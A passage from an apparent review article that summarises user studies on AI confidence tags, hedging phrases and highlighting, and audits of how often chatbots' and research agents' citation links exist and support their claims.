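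A second round of experiments varied the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was either long, short or just that one sentence. The wording strongly affected readers' estimates, which were also higher for longer explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and nine for the single sentences. The extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A chatbot that adds a paragraph of reasoning to a doubtful answer may therefore weaken the effect of a low-confidence tag.

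The rows for matched wording in the table come from a simulation. Participants read confident and hesitant wordings regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the responses where the wording matched the confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept responses to "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study wrongly describes participants as reading wording linked to the model's confidence.

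The cut-offs were chosen to give the best result on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, so a little over half of the improvement remained. People who saw only matched wording for weeks might also come to rely on it more, or less, than people who saw a mixture.

Better judgement of the model didn't lead to better answers. When participants answered the exam questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Matched wording didn't improve their accuracy. It could help them see that the model was probably wrong about a physics problem, but they didn't know enough physics to do better. The value of a low-confidence tag depends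 on what the reader can do next, so it could be more useful to someone with a search engine and a few minutes to check the answer.

### When the tag matches the answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects on decisions. The study gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice came from a simulated AI, scripted to be right on ten of the puzzles.

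On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the quality of the advice, with "high" for a right answer and "low" for a wrong one. The labels were reversed on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with matching labels, and by 2 points after they saw advice with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of mistake. For automation bias, they compared how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. For conservatism bias, they compared how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they switched to the right answer. Both measures are odds ratios, so a value above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the good decision. With matching labels, automation bias was 0.14 and conservatism bias was 0.54. With reversed labels,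 they were 0.46 and 6.29. Even with reversed labels, people who started with the right answer usually kept it when the AI confidently gave a wrong one, but people who started with a wrong answer very often ignored right advice that came with low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but the labels meet a much higher standard than calibration. Answers with a well calibrated 85% tag are wrong 15% of the time. In the experiment's matching cases, every right answer had a high label and every wrong answer a low one, which is an AUROC of 1, against 0.75 to 0.78 for the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what a perfect error detector would achieve than to what users should expect from a chatbot. The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of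 the gain. Every piece of advice carried a label, so the study can't show whether labels are better than no labels.

A simpler description of the main result is that participants evidently followed the labels, so accurate labels helped and reversed ones hurt. They had little reason to believe the labels, since over the whole session the high and low labels matched the advice eight times and were misleading seven times. The experiment is good evidence that confidence labels can change decisions, which ratings of a single screenshot couldn't establish.

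A tag might be accurate on average and still be of little use to a particular reader. For example, answers tagged 80% might be right 90% of the time on questions where the reader already feels sure, and 70% of the time where the reader feels lost. The tag is calibrated overall, but it is too high when the reader most needs it. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this kind of mismatch with 703 people who played an online card game with an AI's help. Players did better when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own. Adjusting the AI's figures to be calibrated at each level of the players' confidence improved both the alignment and the players' results. To make the same adjustment, a chatbot would need a measure of its user's confidence, which current interfaces don't collect.

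### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed found a right answer with a low-confidence tag confusing but acceptable. They were less tolerant of a wrong answer with a high-confidence tag. One said, "I'll be very mad", and added that they would probably not use AI again.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study how users' trust in an AI changes over time. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers. One group saw reasonable confidence figures throughout. After round ten, a second group saw five wrong answers with confidence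 between 70% and 100%, and a third saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%.

People who saw the confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the group that saw reasonable confidence figures throughout, and their bets stayed lower through the 45 ordinary rounds that followed. Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets much less. In another experiment, which mixed trivia and mathematics questions, confident errors on one kind of question also lowered bets on the other.

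Part of this asymmetry comes from the errors themselves. The AI was right about 70% of the time in ordinary rounds, so by round fifteen the second group had seen about eight wrong answers and the third about three. The study had no group that saw five wrong answers given with low confidence, so it did not measure how much of the damage came from the confidence. The experiment by Warren and colleagues did include low-confidence errors. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when participants learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong. The effect of confidence was far smaller. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence tag and by 0.41 after a low one. Some of that difference probably arose because high-confidence tags had already raised trust a little, so it had further to fall.

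A confident error probably reduces trust more than a hesitant right answer. Warren and colleagues conclude that it may be better for chatbots to err towards low confidence, because people see acting on wrong advice as worse than ignoring right advice.

Both kinds of bad tag reduced players' earnings in the betting game as well as their trust. After the five misleading rounds, players earned 4.0 cents a round if they had seen confident errors and 4.2 if they had seen hesitant right answers, against 5.2 in the group with reasonable figures throughout. A company that wants to keep its users may worry most about the confident errors, but the hesitant right answers cost players nearly as much money.

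Li, Yang and colleagues tested the proposal more directly in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy, by 7.2 points when its confidence was too high and by 6.5 points when its confidence was too low.

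Only 26% of the group with the overconfident AI and 29% of the group with the underconfident one recognised the bias. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the bias and gave them feedback on each practice question, after which about three-quarters recognised it. But they also came to trust the AI's answers less and ignored more of its good advice, so their results didn't improve. Designers who add an explanation beside a biased tag may therefore not improve people's judgement.

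How much caution is worth depends on the stakes. Suppose that checking an answer costs the reader $c$, acting on a wrong answer costs $L$, and checking always catches the error. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)L > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If following bad advice about a snake plant is five times as bad as having to check it, the reader should check when confidence is below 80%. If taking a wrong dose is a thousand times as bad as having to check it, the threshold is 99.9%. With an accurate 85% tag, the plant owner accepts the answer and the patient checks it. If a cautious designer lowers the tag to 70%, the patient still checks, but the plant owner now checks too, usually without finding an error.

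This assumes that readers treat the tag as a probability and act on it sensibly, and the interviews suggest that many won't. A patient who thinks 85% means "already verified" might take the wrong dose, and a lower number could prevent that. But so could a plain instruction to check any dose with a pharmacist, which wouldn't make the tag less accurate on every other question. Making the tags accurate would also lower most of them without any added caution, because models tend to overstate their confidence.

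## Does it matter whether uncertainty appears as a number, a sentence or highlighted words?

A chatbot could show uncertainty about when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened by printing "60%" under its answer, beginning with "I'm not sure, but", or shading the year. The number and the sentence usually cover the whole answer, while shading can mark the doubtful part. Warren and colleagues found that labels such as "high confidence" produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, but they measured only ratings of a single screenshot. Other researchers have asked people to answer questions, fix code or check a text, which better shows how each form affects people's decisions.

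### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of expressing uncertainty in words. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided, and they could use any resources. Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong.

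One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
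| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. This is limited evidence for preferring the first person, because when Kim and colleagues compared the two wordings directly, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges.

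The people without any AI did best. They searched the web 93% of the time, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers without hedges, and searching worked better than relying on an AI that was wrong half the time.

The hedges helped even though they were placed at random and so gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group said they had relied on their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

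Hedges also made people reject some right answers. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. For impersonal hedges, the drop was from 94.8% to 83.1% and the rise from 32.8% to 48.0%. If a hedge costs $a$ points of accuracy on right answers and gains $b$ points on wrong ones, it does more good than harm when the share $w$ of hedged answers that are wrong satisfies

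$$w > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

This threshold is about 26% (3.0/11.4) for first-person hedges and about 43% (11.7/26.9) for impersonal ones. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis. Still, a chatbot that says "I'm not sure" before answers that are right 95% of the time would probably make its users less accurate.

Oddly, the impersonal hedges had the larger effect on the answers that contained them. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% when an answer had an impersonal hedge, but only from 79.5% to 73.4% (not a significant change) when it had a first-person one. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, the first-person group still got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with about 33% for both the impersonal group and the group that never saw hedges.

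Participants' own explanations fit this. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. Someone who thinks the AI is limited has a reason to doubt all its answers, not just the answer to a hard question.

In the experiment, the unhedged answers opened with "Yes" or "No", and the hedge replaced that word. Some of the drop in agreement may have come from removing the plain answer rather than adding the hedge, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

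### One score, a score for each step, or shaded words

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted this design to compare levels of detail. They gave 192 people, mostly graduates, eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw the answers alone, and three saw them with a display of uncertainty:

- One score for the whole answer. A red bar showed a percentage that the model gave when asked to rate its response.
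- A score for each reasoning step. A diagram connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. These also came from the model's self-ratings, which the researchers then adjusted.
- Shading for each word. The background was a darker red where the token probabilities were lower.

People who saw the shaded words gave the same answer as the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no display. Agreement rose about as much when the model was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%) as when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%), so the shading made people accept more answers but didn't help them tell right ones from wrong ones. The increase in agreement was significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers compared three displays on about ten outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated.

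Marking doubtful words may make people agree more because most words in a fluent answer have high probabilities and stay pale, and readers take the pale text as approved. *HoT* (2025) reports a similar effect for highlights that mark the facts supporting an answer. These highlights cut the time that 63 students needed to check answers by nearly a quarter, but also tended to make the students believe that the answers were accurate.

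Agreement stayed about the same with the step scores, but participants checked less. They opened a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. That's plausible, but the diagram also set out the arguments for and against each answer, and people may have responded more to those than to the scores. One participant skipped checking because the tool had summarised all the key information.

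None of the displays reliably changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the single score to 65.7% with no display.

Some of the numbers in the paper's text don't match its table of results. The agreement rates above come from the text because they are more consistent with the overall averages. For agreement with wrong answers when there was no display, the table gives 47.2% instead of 51.7%, which would make the effect of shading on wrong answers about twice as large. For link opening with step scores, the text gives 11.8% when the model was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Both are below the overall rate of 31.8%, so the table's figures of about 20% and 37% are more believable.

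A bigger problem is that the three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The shading used token probabilities, while the other two used the model's stated confidence, and each had a different visual design. If the shading and the bar had different effects, the cause could be the level of detail, the source of the estimate or the red text.

Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each level needs its own method and that a uniform design would have been unrealistic. But they note that token probabilities can be averaged over a reasoning step or a whole answer. An experiment that showed the same probabilities at all three levels would have given a cleaner comparison, and could perhaps have been run alongside the realistic one.

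### What people prefer

People like coloured text when the colouring is accurate. In two experiments by Do and colleagues, 208 IBM employees rated ways of showing how well an answer agreed with a source document. The first experiment used an answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of it wrong, beside a source that participants were told to treat as true. Three of the six designs scored whole phrases and three scored single terms. In each set, one design coloured every part of the answer, one coloured only the parts with low scores, and one added the scores as numbers.

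Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase, and ranked it above all the others in the second experiment, which used new questions. This design also raised trust in the AI, measured on a seven-point scale, from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second.

Ratings of how easy the answer felt to check were less consistent. Colouring every phrase raised the rating from 4.29 to 4.74 in the first experiment, but the smaller rise in the second could be due to chance. Putting a number on every term lowered it from 4.81 to 3.57 in the second experiment. Answers in that experiment had 17 or 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first, so clutter is a likely cause. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, some people who saw shaded words called the shading "visual noise", though others found it a useful guide.

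None of these ratings measures whether people found more errors, because participants didn't have to find any. Participants also always saw the plain version first, so they had already read the answer and the source by the time they rated a coloured version. That could make checking feel easier whatever the colours. The colours were also close to ideal, because the researchers had put the errors into the answers themselves and based the scores on what they knew to be wrong.

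People might reasonably trust a system more if it flags its own mistakes, so the rise in trust may not be a problem even though the answer was half wrong. Do and colleagues also report that trust fell among the few participants who had first thought the answer accurate and rose among the rest. They take this as a sign that the colours helped people trust the AI to the right degree. I would expect some of this pattern without any colours, though, since people who give unusually high or low ratings tend to give more average ones the next time.

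### Highlights that mark what the reader has to act on

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two kinds of highlighting. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each fixed three short pieces of faulty Python code written by OpenAI's Codex model. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probabilities, and one had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. The researchers found those tokens by giving the same code to six other programmers and recording which tokens at least four of them edited. The two methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

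In one task, the code was supposed to convert a number to base 7, but it added a stray "0" to every result. The highlights based on edits marked only that "0". The highlights based on probability marked words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return", all of them correct. A low probability may mean only that the model had several good ways to continue, for example when it started a new line or named a variable, just as a chatbot can word the same answer in different ways.

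| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens that programmers tend to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, and found them more useful. With the edit-based highlights they also added less code than with no highlights, but they weren't significantly faster. The differences in tests passed were not significant. The probability-based highlights gave no measurable benefit over no highlights.

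Highlighting also made programmers more likely to change edit-prone tokens. They left 53.5% of these tokens unchanged without highlights and 35.3% with them. For low-probability tokens, the share left unchanged fell only from 76.8% to 73.9%. One programmer described the probability-based highlights as noise and ignored them.

The edit-based highlights had an unfair advantage because they came from people who had already fixed the same code. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has fixed yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on the edits that users of coding tools make every day, but such a model would miss mistakes that users usually fail to notice.

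Highlights also can't mark what is missing. In the base 7 task, deleting the "0" was enough to pass every test, but the code still lacked a line to handle one special case. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted it that way, about the same share as in the other conditions. They did so faster, though, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlight. The numbers are far too small to be sure, but one programmer said of unmarked code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted".

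In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to long written answers. They asked 18 people to prepare an answer for a teammate, with time to check only five statements. One display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, called U-Lens, showed a ranked list of doubtful details, each with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested way to check it.

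Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text without errors when they had the labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, but their judgements of the statements they checked weren't significantly more accurate (72.5% against 62.5%). Since nearly every check with U-Lens was of a real error, participants must often have checked an error and failed to recognise it.

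U-Lens differed from the labels in its ranking, explanations and smaller targets, so the study can't show which of these made the difference. Some participants also said they had paid less attention to the unmarked text, which is a familiar drawback.

### Which form suits which job?

A hedging sentence is a good choice when the whole answer is doubtful and the reader can check it elsewhere. It is hard to miss, and Kim and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that it can reduce overreliance. But it doesn't help the reader find the error, and it loses its value if the chatbot uses it before answers that are nearly always right.

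The single score that Villavicencio and colleagues tested also covered the whole answer, yet it didn't reliably lower agreement, perhaps because people could skip the bar beside the answer, whereas they have to read a hedge to get to the answer. The model's self-ratings may also have been too high on the wrong answers to make people doubt them. Another possible reason is that the participants were more sceptical to begin with. Without any display, they agreed with the AI 67% of the time, compared with 81% in the earlier study, although half of the answers were wrong in both. The two studies used different people and questions, so it's hard to say which of these reasons mattered most.

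A number is more useful than a sentence to someone who has a threshold in mind. A patient who reads "I'm not sure" can't know whether the chance of a wrong dose is 15% or 0.1%. But most people don't seem to want that precision in everyday use. Nearly all the programmers Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed rejected exact figures, and one saw little difference between 80% and 90%. Numbers probably work best for people who make many similar decisions and learn how each one turned out, like the players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game.

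Highlighting suits long answers and code, where the reader needs to know where to look. The studies seem to conflict on whether it works mostly because they based the highlights on different things. Highlights based on token probabilities didn't help the programmers or the people answering medical questions. By contrast, the edit-based highlights came from programmers who had already fixed the same code, and the colours that the IBM employees preferred came from researchers who knew where the errors were.

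A chatbot has no such answer key, but the study by Mei and colleagues suggests that highlights can be useful without one. U-Lens used signals from the model and evidence about each detail, and nearly all of its users' checks found real errors. Another option is a probe like those Obeso and colleagues built to flag invented names and dates. But highlights based on such a probe would leave nearly a third of the inventions unmarked, and the experiments so far suggest that readers may take unmarked text to be correct.

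## How are links attached to an answer, and do the linked pages support it?

A confidence tag may persuade readers to check an answer, but unlike a source link, it doesn't give them a page to check it against. A link is useful for this only if the page exists and supports the claim. How often both are true depends partly on how the system attached the link.

### Retrieve first, write first or quote first

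Most systems retrieve pages before the model writes its answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on answers that come with evidence, and 58% of the approaches that used outside documents worked this way. The system labels each page in the model's input with a short ID and tells the model to write the matching ID after each claim. The interface then turns each ID into a link. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment modelled on commercial AI search, the instruction requires an ID for every factual sentence and forbids sources that the system didn't supply.

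The model writes the ID as ordinary text, so it can put the wrong one after a claim or leave it out. But if the interface accepts only IDs from the search, the model can't invent a web address.

In another 18% of the approaches, the model writes the answer first. A program then takes each claim, searches for a page that supports it and attaches the best match. Gemini's double-check button worked roughly like this.

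*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards, mostly using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Two library experts judged 78% of answers fully supported when the citations came afterwards, and 69% when the model cited as it wrote. On a set of fact-checking claims, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the right sources (27% against 74%). Those figures don't fit the paper's own definitions, under which a method that finds 27% of the right sources can't score above 43% for correctness. The finding that retrieval mattered more than when the citations were added is more reliable. On the same claims, giving the model search results raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

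A third method is to extract exact quotations from the pages and build the answer from them. A program can then confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, which is much harder to do for a paraphrase. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined a research system that used both quotations and paraphrase. It found that 3.8% of the system's quoted snippets were misleading out of context, while 70.8% of the sentences sampled from its paraphrased notes had an error of fact or citation. The comparison favours the snippets, since each came from one known page and couldn't carry the wrong citation, but the gap is large enough to suggest that quoting is safer than paraphrasing.

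### What the reader sees

| Display | What it shows | What it saves the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A small figure that leads to a list of sources | Working out which source goes with which claim |
| Chip | A button with the name of the website | Opening the page to learn who published it |
| Hover card | The page's title and a short preview | Leaving the answer to see what the page is about |
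| Expandable excerpt | The passage that is supposed to support the claim | Searching the page for that passage |

With the first three, the reader usually still has to open the page and find the right sentence. An excerpt makes this unnecessary, but it may leave out a qualification in the page's next paragraph.

To show an excerpt, a system has to record which passage it is citing, and many don't. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of studies cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs, and only 12% cited single sentences. Some links do open the page at a particular passage. According to the AI company Oumi, these are the most common kind of link in AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results.

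None of these formats shows how much of the answer a link covers. A link at the end of a paragraph might support only the last sentence or the whole paragraph.

### Citation recall and precision

Suppose a chatbot writes five statements about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, with six links:

1. The bridge opened in 1932. The linked page agrees.
2. Work began in 1923 and employed about 1,400 people. One linked page gives the year and another gives the number of workers.
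3. The bridge carries trains as well as cars. The linked page agrees.
4. It is the widest long-span bridge in the world. The linked page says that it was the widest until 2012.
5. Climbing it takes about three hours. The linked page is about climbing a bridge in Brisbane.

Citation recall is the share of statements that their links fully support, here three of five, or 60%. Citation precision is the share of links that help to support their statement, here four of six, or 67%. *Wyvern* (2026) gives the usual formulas, where $R_i$ is the set of pages linked to statement $c_i$ and $N$ is the number of statements:

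$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} f(c_i, R_i) \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{r \in R_i} f(c_i, R_i)\, g(c_i, r)}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

The function $f$ is 1 if the pages together fully support the statement, and 0 otherwise. The function $g$ is 1 if page $r$ supports the statement by itself, or if the pages no longer support it once $r$ is removed. Both links on the second statement pass, because each supplies half of the evidence.

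If the chatbot adds a sixth statement without a link, recall falls to 50% and precision stays at 67%. Adding a helpful link can also lower precision. Suppose the second statement gets a third link to another page that gives the year 1923. The two pages with the year now make each other unnecessary, so neither link counts, and precision drops to three of seven links, or 43%.

Neither measure shows whether a statement is true, since an inaccurate page can fully support a false statement. The results also depend on what the judge reads. *InsightRAG* (2026) tells its judge model that it will usually see only a title, an address or similar details, not the full paper. With only those details, the judge can catch a paper on the wrong subject but can't confirm a specific number.

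### How links fail

Some failures are much easier to notice than others. From easiest to hardest:

- **The link is dead.** One click reveals this, although not whether the page has disappeared or never existed.
- **The page is real but on the wrong subject.** The title is often enough to give it away, as with the bridge in Brisbane.
- **The page says something weaker than the answer.** The reader has to find the passage and compare the wording. Someone who skims the page on the fourth statement will see "widest" and move on.
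- **The claim has no link.** There is nothing to click, and the reader may assume that a nearby link covers it.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) suggests that weak support is common. It examined 4,649 citations that three models made to real papers and trials while answering unsolved questions in biomedicine. A model acting as judge found that 37.4% of the sources supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% were the wrong source. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%, so the judges disagreed about which sources were wrong rather than weak.

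### Do the linked pages exist?

Early models often invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its scholarly references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Those models answered without searching the web. Rao and colleagues tested whether models that can search still invent references.

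Researchers took answers to 100 research questions from ten models and requested every web address in them. If an address didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work, and 3% to 13% were apparently invented.

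Rao and colleagues' description of the figures for invented addresses as lower bounds is doubtful, because the archive has gaps. A real page that the archive never saved counts as invented if the page later disappears, which raises the figures.

They also report that deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports, invent web addresses more often than models that run a simpler search (10.7% against 4.8%). The difference comes almost entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of the sample for such agents. OpenAI's version invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

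In a second test, on questions from 32 professional and academic fields, 8.2% of 168,021 web addresses didn't work. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate reached 17.4% in healthcare.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix, because a program can test an address before the reader sees it. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, the share of addresses that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the paper's table of outcomes implies a final share of 2.4% for GPT-5.1, not 0.6%. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because websites blocked it or didn't respond clearly. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

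### Do the pages support the claims?

In 2023, according to the same review of earlier work, links fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that AI search engines wrote. Newer audits still find large gaps. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and scored each link three times: whether it worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Some of the results were:

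| Model | Link works | Right subject | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Readers who only check that a link opens and looks relevant would therefore approve many links that don't support the claim. Newer models aren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse than their predecessors.

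The third score is harsh, however. It tests each link separately, so both links on the second statement about the bridge would fail, and the example would score 33% instead of 67%. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the method also applies it to all earlier sentences in the passage that have no link, so some failures may involve sentences the link was never meant to cover. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with them.

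Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times a model could use its tools, such as web search. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of links that supported the facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

They attribute this to information overload, which is plausible because a model that reads more pages has more chances to mix them up. Deeper research may also lead a model to write more specific claims, which are harder to support, or to put more sentences before each link. The decline wasn't steady, as more than half of GPT-5.4's total drop came between 2 and 10 uses. Still, the experiment counts against the assumption that a report based on more searching has better links.

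Audits like this one run models through programming interfaces, and the finished products can behave differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent the same 380 questions about mental health to three products and to one model from each product's company. The products gave 14.0 citations per response, compared with 9.4 for the models. The difference was largest for OpenAI. ChatGPT cited 641 websites in English alone, while GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only half of the questions and cited 31 websites in the whole test.

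Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by collecting real conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from the same companies. They split each answer into single claims and looked for support for each claim, first in the link right after it, then in the answer's other links, and finally in pages the search had returned but the answer didn't cite.

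The nearest link supported 30% to 46% of claims. Between 14% and 53% had support only in a page the answer didn't cite, and at least 15% to 20% had no support in any page from the search. Invented addresses were rare, at 1% to 2%. On this evidence, a missing or misplaced link is a far more common problem in everyday use than an invented one.

Claims without any support were also less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the nearest link. Claims whose only support was an uncited page averaged 3.33. Readers can't easily tell these from unsupported claims, because neither kind has a link that supports it.

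To protect users' privacy, Amani and colleagues had each company's own models judge its answers. The models agreed with people on 93% of a sample of decisions about whether the sources supported the answers, which is better than most of these audits can show. But each platform had a different judge, so small differences between platforms may not mean much.

Estimates can differ widely even for one product. Oumi ran about 4,000 difficult factual questions through Google Search and analysed the AI Overviews whose links it could check. About 91% had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported, and the links supported 67% of the individual claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found far fewer unsupported claims, about one in nine (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*).

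Part of the difference probably comes from Oumi's method. It kept only overviews whose links all pointed to particular passages, and it checked only those passages, so support elsewhere on the page didn't count. Google objected that the questions weren't typical of real searches and that some reference answers were wrong. Oumi used its own model to judge support and checked a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate overviews. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes its tools for building such models.

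Oumi's comparison over time is more informative because it used the same method twice. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

### Where in a research system do the errors start?

Many research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. A searcher finds pages and summarises them, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A citation can go wrong at any of these steps. Hirsch and colleagues used 20 research questions to trace errors in three open-source systems. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

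For each sentence without proper support, they compared the last agent's output with the material it had received. If that agent had made a mistake, they blamed it and stopped. Otherwise they moved back to the agent before it. They sorted the mistakes into four types:

- The agent stated something that its material didn't support.
- It relied on material that had no citation.
- It left out the citation.
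- It cited only some of the sources it needed.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. The method is also biased towards blaming the orchestrator, because the search stops there if both agents made a mistake in the same sentence.

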